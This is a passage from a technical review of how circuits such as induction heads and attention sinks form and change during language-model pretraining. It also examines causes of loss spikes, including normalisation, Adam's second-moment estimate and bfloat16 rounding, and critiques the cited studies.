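The function $f$ measures how much the head raises the logit of the correct token on repeated random sequences, and $\mathcal{L}(z)$ is the model's loss on example $z$. Both gradients are taken with respect to the head's weights only. A training step on $z$ moves these weights in the direction $-\nabla\mathcal{L}(z)$, so the score is positive if that step makes the head better at copying. The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the training loss, and its inverse gives less weight to directions in which a small step would sharply raise the loss on other examples.

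The formula's derivation assumes that the model is at a minimum of its loss, which isn't true while a head is still forming. Chen and colleagues therefore tested the scores by retraining. For the 14-million-parameter model, they scored all 1,024,000 sequences from steps 1,000 to 1,999 and picked the top 100,000. Discarding the gradients from these sequences delayed or weakened the induction head, while inserting duplicates of them made it form sooner. Doing the same with randomly chosen sequences had almost no effect. The pattern was the same at all four model sizes and also for previous-token heads. The heads' scores eventually reached similar levels with or without the selected sequences, so these sequences evidently affect how fast the head forms more than whether it forms.

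The most influential tenth of the examples accounted for up to half of the total positive influence. Many were XML files with recurring tags, LaTeX, program code or database rows, and one was a meaningless string that repeated "Aczg" over and over. This fits the suspicion that a minority of very repetitive passages causes much of the circuit's formation. But repetition doesn't fully explain their influence, because Chen and colleagues also inserted examples that matched the selected ones in repeated word pairs and triples, domain and entropy, and these had a smaller effect.

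Examples selected for one induction head also strengthened the others, and their influence on induction heads was about ten times as large as on other heads. The useful patterns also carried over between models. Chen and colleagues had a language model describe the patterns in the smallest model's top 2,000 examples and write programs that generate new text with the same structure. Adding this text raised the induction scores of all four models by 10 to 16 per cent by the end of the period they tracked. In the largest model, this text worked better than text derived from that model's own top examples.

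In these experiments, in-context learning rose and fell with the induction heads, and Chen and colleagues present this as direct causal evidence that the heads support in-context learning. The intervention is not specific enough to support that claim. Discarding an example's gradient prevents the whole network from learning from that example, so repetitive text might improve in-context learning partly through other components. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that hidden common causes remain possible.

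The claim that model size has no effect may not hold for very small models, since Aoyama and colleagues tested none below 50 million parameters. With Pythia's batch and context size, the law predicts an onset at about step 390, but the induction score of the 14-million-parameter Pythia model rose only between steps 1,200 and 2,000. The period that Chen and colleagues chose to cover the rise in the 160-million-parameter model had ended by step 800.

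### Steady data and a sudden change

Chen and colleagues looked for a special batch of data that might have set off the induction head's abrupt formation, but found that influential examples were spread evenly over the whole period. By itself, this finding is weak evidence that no such batch exists. As they describe it, their algorithm scores every example against the same set of weights, so an example's score depends on its content and not on when the model saw it. In well-mixed data, influential examples would therefore be spread evenly whatever had happened during training.

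In the smallest model, Chen and colleagues replaced the influential examples in steps 1,400 to 1,500 with influential examples from an earlier period, from just before that window, or from several hundred steps later. All three replacements supported the head's growth clearly better than random examples did, so no particular batch was indispensable. In another run, they discarded the gradients of a random 95 per cent of the examples in the window, and the induction score still rose.

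They conclude that the head forms by steady accumulation and that the transition follows once the model has seen a critical number of tokens. Steady data can still produce an abrupt change, because an example's effect depends on the model's current weights. Softmax can turn a steady climb in attention scores into a jump in attention, and because the parts of an induction circuit increase each other's gradients, the same text strengthens a half-formed circuit much more than an untrained one. In one of the insertion experiments, natural examples spread over steps 900 to 1,400 helped more than the same number inserted all at once after step 900. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to disruption from a burst of unusual data, but the later examples may also have had more effect because they reached a partly formed head.

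A critical number of tokens is harder to defend, because under the law of Aoyama and colleagues that number is 46 million in one training run and 0.82 billion in another. The quantity that stays roughly constant is $U B^{0.37} C^{0.62}$, so doubling the number of tokens in each update less than doubles the update's contribution. This also makes the masking result less surprising. Discarding 95 per cent of a Pythia batch leaves about 51 sequences. If progress depended on tokens alone, the circuit would need 20 times as many updates to form, but under the law it needs only about three times as many ($20^{0.37} \approx 3$). Most examples in such a large batch add little to the gradient beyond what the others contribute, so the head can keep forming without them.

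## Do circuits in language models stay the same after they form?

An induction circuit forms within the first few per cent of a language model's training. Studies that follow models to the end of training find that their abilities usually last, but that the attention heads that implement them often change.

The most detailed evidence on induction comes from *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026), a single-author preprint that follows three public language models through training. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers with about a billion parameters each. OLMoE 1B-7B is a mixture-of-experts model with seven billion parameters, only about one billion of which are used for each token. Xu mentions ten checkpoints per model but lists nine, nine and eight.

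At each checkpoint, Xu ran the model on 2,000 sequences of 256 random tokens with the pattern A B … A and recorded where each head attended from the last A. A head that attends to B shows the induction pattern, and one that attends to the earlier A is a duplicate-token head. Selectivity is the attention on either target divided by a baseline for the other positions, and Xu counts a head as part of the induction circuit once its selectivity reaches 50. If the baseline is the average over the other 255 positions, this threshold is fairly low, because a head reaches it with only 16 per cent of its attention on B ($0.164 / (0.836/255) \approx 50$).

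### When the circuits appear

| Model | First public checkpoint | Three induction heads | Half of all heads are attention sinks | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 2 million tokens | 6 billion | 300 billion | 300 billion |
| OLMo 1B | 2 billion | 23 billion | 264 billion | 3,048 billion |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 20 billion | 20 billion | 419 billion | 5,117 billion |

By Xu's count, about two thirds of the heads in the final induction circuit appear within the first 0.3 to 2 per cent of training. The dates in the table are upper bounds. OLMoE already has at least five induction heads at its first public checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, so they could have formed at any time before then. In Pythia, the main series of checkpoints jumps from 1.1 to 6.3 billion tokens, and the selectivity of the strongest final head rises from 4 to 172 over that gap. In a separate test of the method,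 Xu found that one Pythia head had already reached 125 at 2.1 billion tokens.

OLMo processes about 2.1 million tokens per update, so the batch-and-context law of Aoyama and colleagues predicts an onset at 0.7 billion tokens if OLMo's sequences are 4,096 tokens long, or 0.8 billion if they are 2,048. Both dates fall before the first public checkpoint. Xu's date for OLMo is about thirty times later, mainly because Xu waits for three heads to cross a threshold, whereas the law dates the moment when the best head's score starts to rise. One of Xu's tables shows the first of OLMo's three final induction heads above the threshold at 2 billion tokens, although the text puts the circuit's first appearance at about 10 billion. The law could also be inaccurate for OLMo, since Aoyama and colleagues fitted it only to GPT-2-style and Pythia models.

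A head can start to specialise before it shows the induction pattern. Xu measured the effective number of directions along which a head's output varies across sequences. For the head that was Pythia's strongest induction head at the end of training, this number rose from 3 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens, while its attention to B was still below the baseline. The head may have had a different function at first. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) reports that some heads in a small language model began by predicting common word sequences and later became previous-token heads.

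### Heads that attend to the first token

Many heads in trained language models put much of their attention on the first token, whatever it is, a pattern called an attention sink. Attention weights must sum to one, so a head has to attend somewhere even when no token is relevant, and a fixed position that carries little information is a harmless choice. Xu counts a head as a sink if it favours the first token over all other targets, with a selectivity of at least 30.

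| Tokens seen | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–23 billion | 30% | 0% | 4% |
| 80–117 billion | 46% | 7% | 42% |
| 264–419 billion | 58% | 70% | 51% |
| End of training | 58% | 81% | 76% |

Xu concludes that in OLMo and OLMoE, sinks form 10 to 20 times later than induction circuits. This compares when three induction heads have formed with when more than a hundred sinks have. It is much less certain which kind of head appears first. OLMoE has both at its first checkpoint, and Pythia has both at 6 billion tokens, when 14 of its 128 heads are already sinks. Only OLMo's checkpoints show one kind before the other, with three induction heads at 23 billion tokens and no sinks at 52 billion, but another passage in the paper contradicts this by reporting a first sink at 10 billion. In all three models, sinks continue to spread long after the first induction heads have formed.

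OLMo's share of sinks rises from 7 to 70 per cent between two neighbouring checkpoints. Xu calls this a sharp phase transition, but the checkpoints are 147 billion tokens apart, about half the length of Pythia's entire training, so the change could have been gradual.

Xu attributes the smoother rise in OLMoE to its architecture, reasoning that both models were trained on the same web corpus, DCLM. But their training data may have differed. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) report in *Crosscoding Through Time* that the 1B OLMo model they study was trained on Dolma, although it may be a different release from Xu's. Pythia differs from OLMo in its data, number of heads and other design details, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of the data.

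Sinks start in the middle layers and spread outwards. In OLMoE, the third layer gets its first sink after about 2.5 trillion tokens, more than a hundred times as many as the middle layers took. The first two layers never get sinks in any of the three models, and the third and fourth never do in Pythia.

Xu calls the lack of sinks in the first two layers a property of the architecture, because it holds from random initialization onwards. But no layer has sinks at initialization, so the difference between layers must arise during training. Xu suggests but does not test that this may happen because a sink becomes useful only once earlier layers have mixed information from several positions.

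### Measuring turnover

To compare the early induction circuit with the final one, Xu uses the Jaccard overlap. It divides the number of heads that two sets share by the number of heads that appear in at least one of them:

$$J(E,F) = \frac{|E \cap F|}{|E \cup F|}$$

The figures for Pythia imply the following membership. Layers and heads count from zero.

| Head | Selectivity at 6 billion tokens | Selectivity at 300 billion tokens |
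|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, head 4 | 172 | 182 |
| Layer 7, head 1 | Above 50 | Above 50 |
| Layer 5, head 7 | 164 | About 50, no longer counted |
| Two other heads | Above 50 | Below 50 |
| Layer 7, head 0 | Below 50 | 113 |

The early circuit, at 6 billion tokens, has five heads, and the final one has three. They share two of the six heads that appear in either circuit, so the overlap is 2/6, or 0.33. A researcher who identified the circuit at the early checkpoint would have found two of the three final heads, along with three that later dropped out.

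The overlap is also 0.33 in OLMo, but for a different reason. OLMo's early circuit appears to consist of a single head, which stays while two others join, so the overlap is 1/3 even though no early head is lost. Some heads must have changed in between, because three heads pass the threshold at 23 billion tokens but the three final heads do not all pass it until the end. OLMoE has an overlap of 0.29, and its two most selective early heads lose nearly all their selectivity, falling from 165 and 156 to 3 and 1.

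An overlap of a third is still far more than chance would produce. Random sets of five and three heads from Pythia's 128 would share no heads 89 per cent of the time. The overlap also doesn't depend much on the threshold, staying between 0.2 and 0.5 for thresholds from 30 to 100. But with so few heads, adding or removing one changes the overlap considerably. Xu also had only one training run of each model, and another run might show a different rate of turnover.

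Sinks behave differently. Xu found no head in any model that became a sink and later stopped being one.

### Lost pattern, lasting role

A head that no longer attends to B might still help the model predict B. Xu therefore switched off the heads that had lost the induction pattern and measured how often the model still predicted B. For comparison, Xu also switched off random heads from the same layers.

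| Heads switched off | Change in accuracy when the circuit formed | Change at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: early induction heads that became sinks | −10.2 points | +0.3 points |
| OLMoE: early induction heads that lost the pattern | −10.3 points | −4.0 points |
| OLMoE: one of these, now a duplicate-token head | not reported | −3.1 points |
| OLMoE: another, now a sink | not reported | −0.3 points |

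Heads that had become sinks no longer mattered to the task, but the one that had become a duplicate-token head still did. Another head in OLMoE had always been a duplicate-token head and had never shown the induction pattern, yet switching it off lowered performance by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads. The selectivity threshold therefore misses some heads that the task depends on, and turnover measured with it overstates how much of the working circuit changes.

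Xu explains this by treating duplicate detection as one step of the induction circuit. But the standard two-head circuit has no such step, because its induction head attends directly from A to B. Duplicate-token heads could help in another way, for example by passing on the position of the earlier A so that a later head can attend to the token after it. The ablations show that these heads matter, but they don't show how, because Xu did not trace which heads use their output.

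The models also got worse at these random sequences after the circuits formed. When the circuits formed, switching off the early heads lowered accuracy by about 10 points, so the intact models must have been right at least 10 per cent of the time. By the end of training, they were right only 4 to 5 per cent of the time. The same decline may not have happened on ordinary text, where Olsson and colleagues found that in-context learning stayed level after the transition. The low final accuracy also makes the final ablations hard to interpret, since a loss of 4 points is almost all the accuracy the models had left.

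### A stable algorithm with changing heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, had already found that heads exchange roles. They followed Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens. One of their tasks asks the model to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The final models solve it in three steps:

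1. Induction heads, and in most models duplicate-token heads, register that "John" has occurred twice.
2. A second group of heads uses this information to steer later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it, while other heads lower the probability of "John".

In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover at about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. On another task, a head that promotes the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", lost this function late in training just as a different head gained it, and performance hardly changed.

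To test whether the algorithm had stayed the same, Tigges and colleagues looked for the heads that filled each role at every checkpoint and measured how much of the relevant effect passed through them. Once the circuit had formed, the shares stayed fairly steady, generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the last step. This is good evidence that the three steps remain the model's main route to the answer, though a second method could develop in the remaining part without changing the measure much. Tigges and colleagues traced the algorithm for this task only, in a single family of models, and they expect that harder tasks might behave differently.

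Some of their scores for individual heads depend on the output matrix, which turns the final vectors into logits and also changes during training. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can distort dates. After "The keys to the cabinet", an early Pythia-1B checkpoint ranks "is" above "are". Applying the output matrix from the end of training to the same internal vector reverses the order, so the vector already contained the information that the early matrix failed to decode. In Pythia, this matrix reorganises most between 0.4 and 1.1 per cent of training, or roughly 1 to 3 billion tokens. That overlaps with when name movers first appear, so their starting dates may be somewhat off. The reorganisation is unlikely to explain why one name mover stopped at 30 billion tokens, long afterwards, and it doesn't affect Xu's selectivity scores, which are based on attention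 patterns.

Heads that help with particular facts seem to change more than general-purpose ones. Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (*Time Course MechInterp*, 2025) gave OLMo-7B prompts such as "Canada has the capital city of" at 40 checkpoints and at the end of training. The set of heads that contributed to most kinds of token remained similar to the final set. For heads that contributed only to individual answers, the overlap with the final set was 0.2 even at the last checkpoint before the end.

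Two things partly explain this low figure. First, more than two thirds of training takes place between the last intermediate checkpoint, at 838 billion tokens, and the final model, at 2,731 billion. Second, a head counts as answer-specific only if it has no broader role, so a head that still supports the same answer drops out of the set once it begins to help elsewhere. Hakimi and colleagues report that specialised heads tend to become more general.

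### Following features instead of heads

Heads are convenient to track because each one has a fixed place in the network. The information that heads exchange is harder to follow, because its directions in the residual stream can change between checkpoints. Crosscoders address this problem. A crosscoder describes the model's internal vectors at all checkpoints as sums of a few features taken from one shared list:

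$$\hat a^{(s)}(x) = b^{(s)} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i^{(s)}$$

Here $\hat a^{(s)}(x)$ approximates the vector for token $x$ at checkpoint $s$, and $b^{(s)}$ is a constant. The number $f_i(x)$ measures how strongly feature $i$ responds to the token, and it is the same for all checkpoints. The direction $d_i^{(s)}$ can change between checkpoints. If its length is close to zero, the feature is absent at that checkpoint.

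Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, fitted crosscoders to the middle layers of two Pythia models at 32 checkpoints. Most learned features began to form around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens, and most were present at more than 60 per cent of the checkpoints. That is close to the maximum for a feature that formed at step 1,000, because only 21 of the 32 checkpoints (66 per cent) come at or after that step.

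The features' directions were less stable. Around step 1,000, most features turned almost at right angles to their earlier directions, and afterwards they kept rotating slowly. So a feature can persist while the vector that represents it changes, and the components that read it then have to adapt. However, the method partly guarantees this persistence. Because $f_i(x)$ is the same throughout, the method would count a feature that began to respond to different tokens as one feature ending and another beginning.

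In the larger model, features that signal an induction pattern appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000 (21 to 210 billion tokens). Tigges and colleagues found that induction heads form in most Pythia models soon after 2 billion tokens. The model therefore seems to keep developing its representation of repeated patterns long after its heads can copy them.

Bayazit and colleagues find more change because they count only the features that matter for one task, subject-verb agreement. In Pythia-1B, accuracy on this task rises from about 50 to over 90 per cent between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, then stays level until 286 billion. They estimate how each feature's effect on the task is distributed over three checkpoints.

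| Feature responds to | Share at 1 billion tokens | Share at 4 billion | Share at 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early features often respond to particular word pieces, and later ones more often to grammatical categories. The most important features at 4 billion tokens largely remain important at 286 billion, but others gain or lose importance while accuracy stays the same. This is compatible with the long feature lifetimes that Ge and colleagues report, since a feature can persist after the task stops depending on it.

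According to *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026), features in two small Pythia models appear, disappear and reorganise about 40 times faster in the first 1 per cent of training than afterwards, and a core of about 50 stable features is largely in place by the end of that period. Heads can still change roles much later, as the name mover did at 10 per cent of training.

### What persists

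The function is the most durable of the three. On ordinary text and simple tasks, a model rarely gets worse at something it has learned to do. The main exception is the weaker result on Xu's random sequences. The algorithm also appears to persist, but the direct evidence comes from one task in one family of models. The particular heads are the least durable, apart from attention sinks.

Gradient descent does not specifically preserve which heads a circuit uses, because the loss depends only on the model's output. A function can move from one head to another without raising the loss as long as the total effect stays the same. Several heads often contribute to the same function, as in the small induction models of Singh and colleagues, so these shifts can happen gradually. After further training, a description of a circuit's steps is therefore more likely to remain correct than a list of its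 heads.

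## Where does training lose time or become unstable?

When one head takes over another's function, the loss hardly changes and training loses no time. Training can lose time when the loss stays on a plateau for many updates. The loss can also spike, and engineers may then have to return to an earlier checkpoint and discard the work done since. A network can also use a lot of data to build a circuit that an easier task could have prepared. Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. Adam, for example, shortens plateaus considerably but also contributes to several kinds of loss spike.

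### The share of a run spent on plateaus

In the main run on the 12-digit task, the loss first dropped around epoch 250 of 1,000, so the plateau took up about a quarter of training. Induction circuits in language models start to form much earlier in training, at about step 390 of about 143,000 in a Pythia model, by the batch-and-context law. Forming the circuit immediately would save less than 0.3 per cent of the updates, and probably far less, because the model learns other things in the meantime. Circuits for harder tasks may have longer plateaus, but those plateaus would be hard to see in the total loss, which averages over everything the model predicts.

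Repeated tokens and Adam sped up learning on small tasks, but each speed-up was for a single ability in a small model, so it doesn't translate into time saved on a large training run.

### Normalisation near the origin

The two-dimensional clustering-head model also produces loss spikes, and Odonnat and colleagues used their plots to look for the causes. One cause is normalisation. The feedforward layer reads only the direction of the sequence embedding, $f(x) = x/\lVert x\rVert$, and a vector close to the origin can change direction very easily. If an update moves $x$ sideways by a distance $s$, the direction turns by

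$$\arctan\frac{s}{\lVert x\rVert}$$

| Length of the vector | Turn after a sideways step of 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6° |
| 0.1 | 5.7° |
| 0.01 | 45° |
| 0.001 | 84° |

A step straight towards the origin is different. With $u = x/\lVert x\rVert$ and a step of length $\eta$,

$$f(x - \eta u) = \begin{cases} u & \text{if } \eta < \lVert x\rVert \\ -u & \text{if } \eta > \lVert x\rVert \end{cases}$$

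so the direction stays the same until the step overshoots the origin, and then it reverses. The gradient of $f$ gives no warning of this, because small movements towards the origin have no effect on the direction. Such a step can still occur, since all sequences share the same query and value matrix. An update that helps most of them can carry one of them past the origin.

Gradients make the problem worse because the gradient through the normalisation contains the factor $1/\lVert x\rVert$. If plain gradient descent could move $x$ directly, its steps perpendicular to $x$ would get longer as $x$ approached the origin, and halving the distance to the origin would roughly quadruple the angle each step turns $x$.

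### Clusters next to a steep boundary

The other cause is a sharp decision boundary in the feedforward layer. Odonnat and colleagues show the loss jumping between epochs 642 and 643 in one run and between epochs 810 and 811 in another. The sequence embeddings barely move in either case, but they lie so close to the boundary that the small movement changes their classification. Boundaries become this sharp when the layer has large weights, or many small weights that push in the same direction.

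As an invented example, suppose the difference between the two logits changes by 200 per unit of distance from the boundary. A point 0.02 on the correct side has a logit difference of 4, so the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.98 and the loss is 0.02. If an update moves the point 0.04 across the boundary, it ends up equally far on the wrong side and the loss rises to 4.0. If the boundary were one tenth as steep, the same movement would raise the loss only from 0.51 to 0.91.

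Clustering makes such a jump larger, because sequences that the model treats alike sit at the same point and cross the boundary together. In the example, if one of the largest clusters, with 10 of the 32 beginnings, crossed the boundary, accuracy would fall from 100 to 69 per cent in a single update and the average loss would rise from 0.02 to about 1.3.

The two causes can also act together, since a sudden turn can carry a point across a boundary that wasn't especially close. But a steep feedforward boundary can't explain every spike. *Revisiting Transformers through the Lens of Low Entropy and Dynamic Sparsity* (2025) reports spikes in small transformers with only attention layers.

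Gradient norms spike at the same moments as the loss in the two-dimensional model and in versions with 3 and 64 dimensions. The norm rises above 1,000 in the 64-dimensional run. Odonnat and colleagues interpret this as an overlong step that takes the model out of a low-loss region, followed by large updates that bring it back. But the shared timing doesn't help identify the cause. Every term of the gradient contains the prediction error, so any sudden error would produce a gradient spike.

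### Smoothing the normalisation

Odonnat and colleagues suggest replacing the normalisation by

$$f(x) = \sigma(\lVert x\rVert)\,\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert}$$

where $\sigma$ is a smooth function that equals 0 at the origin and 1 from a length of 1 onwards. If $\sigma(r)$ is close to $r$ for short vectors, the sideways step that turned a vector of length 0.01 by 45 degrees still turns it, but the output moves by only 0.01 instead of 0.77. They offer this as an idea to validate at larger scale and report no test of it. The abstract of the retitled version, *A Mechanistic Study of Transformers Training Dynamics*, attributes the spikes to the normalisation layers but does not mention the remedy.

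The change could have side effects. The sequence embeddings in the plotted circuits are shorter than 1, so this function would alter the feedforward layer's input for all of them, not just the few near the origin.

Large models already use a much weaker form of smoothing. RMSNorm, as described in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, adds a small constant $\epsilon$ under the root:

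$$y = \frac{x}{\sqrt{\lVert x\rVert^2/d + \epsilon}}$$

This limits the sensitivity at the origin only for extremely short vectors. With two dimensions and $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, a vector of length 0.01 is still normalized to 99 per cent of full length. The K2-Horizon models had many loss spikes despite this constant, but $\epsilon$ has little effect on vectors of ordinary length, so the spikes are not evidence against the stronger smoothing.

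### Adam's outdated estimate

Steep functions explain why a step can do a lot of damage, but not why the step was so long. Adam is one possible reason. For each weight it keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient $g$ and a running average $v$ of its square:

$$m_s = \beta_1 m_{s-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_s, \qquad v_s = \beta_2 v_{s-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_s^2, \qquad \theta_{s+1} = \theta_s - \eta\,\frac{m_s}{\sqrt{v_s}}$$

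(The formula omits a correction for the first steps and a small constant in the denominator.) Common values are $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, so $v$ changes much more slowly than $m$. Suppose a weight's gradient has long been 1, then jumps to 100 and stays there. The weight's steps grow to about 6.6 times their usual length before $v$ adjusts if $\beta_2 = 0.999$, but never exceed 1.1 times that length if $\beta_2 = 0.95$.

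Training can also become unstable after a period of near-zero gradients. During that period, Adam's $v$ shrinks by 0.1 per cent per step, so after about 1,400 steps the same gradient would produce a step twice as long. On a loss surface with curvature $\lambda$, gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1 - \eta\lambda$ at each step. If $\lambda$ is above $2/\eta$, each step ends farther from the minimum than it began. Under Adam, this threshold applies roughly to $\lambda/\sqrt{v}$ instead of $\lambda$, so a shrinking $v$ can make training unstable even if the loss surface stays the same.

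*Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) observed this sequence in an eight-layer transformer with about 10 million parameters. Before each of seven spikes, $v$ shrank at almost exactly the rate set by $\beta_2$ for the embeddings and value matrices. The curvature along the gradient then stayed above $2/\eta$ for a sustained period, and the loss spiked. Lowering $\beta_2$ reduced the spikes, both in this model and in a language model with 187 million parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. This is better evidence than a match between two curves because the experiment directly changes the suspected cause.

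Other work is consistent with this account but doesn't confirm it. In the small runs of *Revisiting Transformers through the Lens of Low Entropy and Dynamic Sparsity*, gradient descent with momentum produced no spikes, while optimisers that rely mainly on $v$ produced more than usual. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) describes a chemistry model whose loss jumped and never recovered. Its developers prevented the jumps by lowering $\beta_2$ and moving the normalisation to before the feedforward layers. Because they made both changes, the effect of either one alone is unclear.

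*COPUS* (2026) attributes the brief spikes that follow a joint increase in batch size and learning rate to an outdated $v$. That explanation is incomplete because a larger batch averages out noise and so usually makes gradients smaller, in which case an outdated $v$ would shorten the steps. The higher learning rate alone may be enough to cause these spikes.

Odonnat and colleagues trained their model with Adam and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, so an outdated $v$ could have contributed to their spikes. It may have made some steps too long, and the normalisation and the steep boundaries may then have turned those steps into large errors. Repeating their runs with a lower $\beta_2$ would help separate these factors.

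### Rounding errors late in training

Some instabilities appear only after very long training. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) study runs that look healthy for most of training and then deteriorate permanently. They trace these failures to the output matrix that produces the logits.

For each prediction, the gradients with respect to the logits add up to zero over the vocabulary. Gradient descent with momentum keeps this sum at zero, but Adam does not, because it rescales each token's gradient separately. If three tokens have gradients of −0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, and these are their usual sizes, Adam turns them into about −1, 1 and 1, which add up to 1. Over many steps, the average logit drifts away from zero.

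In exact arithmetic the drift would be harmless, since adding the same number to all logits leaves the probabilities unchanged. But models usually compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that, between 512 and 1,024, can represent only multiples of 4. If two tokens have logits of 1 and 0, the first gets 73 per cent of the probability. If both logits drift up by 1,000, bfloat16 rounds both to 1,000 and the tokens become equally likely.

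Chen and colleagues tested whether rounding causes the failures by training models with 28 million parameters on 16 billion tokens and varying only the precision of the output layer.

| Output layer | Result |
|---|---|
| Stored and computed in bfloat16 | Fails first |
| Stored in 32 bits, computed in bfloat16 | Fails later |
| Stored and computed in 32 bits | Stable with all five random seeds |

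The logits grew in all three settings, so growth alone was not enough to destabilise training. Three remedies that need less computation also prevented the failures: penalising large logits, subtracting the average output vector after each step, and training only the output matrix by gradient descent with momentum. The last keeps Adam for the rest of the network, where it may still shorten plateaus. Its final loss was competitive, but final loss doesn't measure whether some circuits formed later than they otherwise would have.

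Chen and colleagues demonstrated this cause only under demanding conditions. They left out weight decay, which would have delayed the failures, and used a peak learning rate of 0.1 in the precision experiment. They caution that spikes arising naturally in larger models may behave differently.

They also studied brief spikes from which the loss recovers. In five matched pairs of runs, these spikes were much rarer when each normalisation layer had learnable gains, which rescale the coordinates after normalisation, so normalisation matters in language models too. But the resemblance to the two-dimensional model may be superficial, because a gain acts on the vector after its length has been fixed and so does not prevent sudden turns near the origin, and because Chen and colleagues connect these spikes to swings in the output logits.

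Attention scores can grow too large as well. When the query and key matrices are large, a small relative change in either shifts the scores enough to redirect a head's attention. Query-key normalisation limits this by giving every query and key a fixed length before they are compared. If that length is $\sqrt d$ in a head with $d$ dimensions, every score lies between $-\sqrt d$ and $\sqrt d$ (leaving aside learned gains). With 64 dimensions, the range is −8 to 8, so scores can still differ by 16, more than the 13.1 that a head needs to put 99.9 per cent of its attention on one of 512 tokens. Chen and colleagues used this normalisation in all their runs to exclude attention scores as a source of spikes, so their results do not measure how much it helps.

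### What spikes cost in large runs

The K2 Team counted loss spikes in the pretraining of six models. A spike is a rise in the loss above its recent median by more than five times its typical fluctuation. A rollback returns the run to a checkpoint more than 250 steps back and discards everything after it.

| Parameters | Steps kept | Spikes in the final run | Spikes in discarded parts | Rollbacks | Deepest rollback, in steps |
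|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 0.6 million | 65 | 2 | 3 | 6,005 |
| 3.7 billion | 1.1 million | 225 | 1 | 1 | 453 |
| 7 billion | 1.1 million | 403 | 106 | 43 | 22,124 |
| 32 billion | 1.1 million | 100 | 5 | 13 | 2,747 |
| 36 billion | 1.1 million | 30 | 3 | 5 | 2,072 |
| 375 billion, first phase | 0.21 million | 83 | 184 | 29 | 4,217 |
| 375 billion, second phase | 0.24 million | 71 | 38 | 11 | 3,761 |

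These figures give only an upper limit on how many steps rollbacks discarded. The first phase of the largest model kept 210,000 steps and had 29 rollbacks, the deepest of which was 4,217 steps, so rollbacks discarded fewer than about 122,000 steps. Most spikes wasted little training, and half of those that remained in the first phase lasted four steps or fewer.

The data alone can't explain the spikes. The 7- and 32-billion-parameter models trained on the same batches in the same order, but the smaller had 509 spikes and the larger 105. The 3.7- and 36-billion-parameter models also shared their batches and had 226 and 33 spikes, respectively. In both pairs the larger model had fewer spikes, contrary to reports from smaller experiments that spikes become more common with size or depth, but the models in each pair differ in more than size.

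One episode suggests that loss spikes depend partly on the state of the network. At about step 199,540, the loss of the largest model jumped, and the team resumed from step 199,500. Five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 failed within the next few steps. After a rollback to step 196,000, the run passed the same point without a spike. If the replays used the same batches, as the repeated failures suggest, the spike needed both those batches and a vulnerable set of weights or optimiser averages. PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, had roughly 20 spikes. According to *COPUS*, its developers went back about 100 steps each time and skipped the batch that triggered the spike. Chen and colleagues add that the same batches caused no spikes when the developers replayed them from other checkpoints. In Chen and colleagues' own small models, skipping such batches only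 postponed the next spike.

The K2 Team suspects that spikes continued late into training because the learning rate stayed at its peak. In the six runs with a constant rate, 43 to 67 per cent of the spikes came in the first 40 per cent of training. In the only run whose rate declined, the share was 91 per cent. But that run also trained the smallest model, on less data, so the comparison does not isolate the learning rate. Gradient norms could be used to predict a spike only in the last ten steps before it, when it may already have begun.

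The causes of these spikes therefore remain unknown. As in the clustering-head model, a vulnerable network fails suddenly, but the K2 Team did not trace the spikes to vectors near the origin or to steep feedforward boundaries. An outdated $v$ and rounding errors are also possible causes, but the evidence for them comes from much smaller models.

### Preparing a circuit on an easier task

Training can also waste data when a network has to learn a hard task from scratch. With 2,048 training sequences and 1,000 epochs, the clustering-head model learned nothing when trained to add modulo 5 or higher. Odonnat and colleagues therefore trained networks for 1,000 epochs with modulus $p = 2$, added an embedding for the digit 2, and continued for another 1,000 epochs with $p = 3$.

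This should help because the two tasks share the same invariances, which are clearer in the easier task. Its training set covers about 40 per cent of possible inputs, a far larger share than for $p = 3$. A network that has merged its first five position embeddings can keep that part of the circuit and only has to place the new digit and learn the new answers.

Odonnat and colleagues repeated the experiment with target tasks up to $p = 10$, using about 250 runs per setting. Networks that started with $p = 2$ had higher average and best accuracy than networks trained only on the harder task. Only networks that had formed the six ideal clusters in the first stage later reached 100 per cent accuracy on $p = 3$. This suggests the circuit itself carried over, although favourable initial weights could have helped in both stages.

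Flaws can also carry over from one training stage to the next. In one network, the head still gave some attention to zeros and ones at positions 7 and 10 after the second stage, and the value matrix cancelled the effect, much as it had after the first stage.

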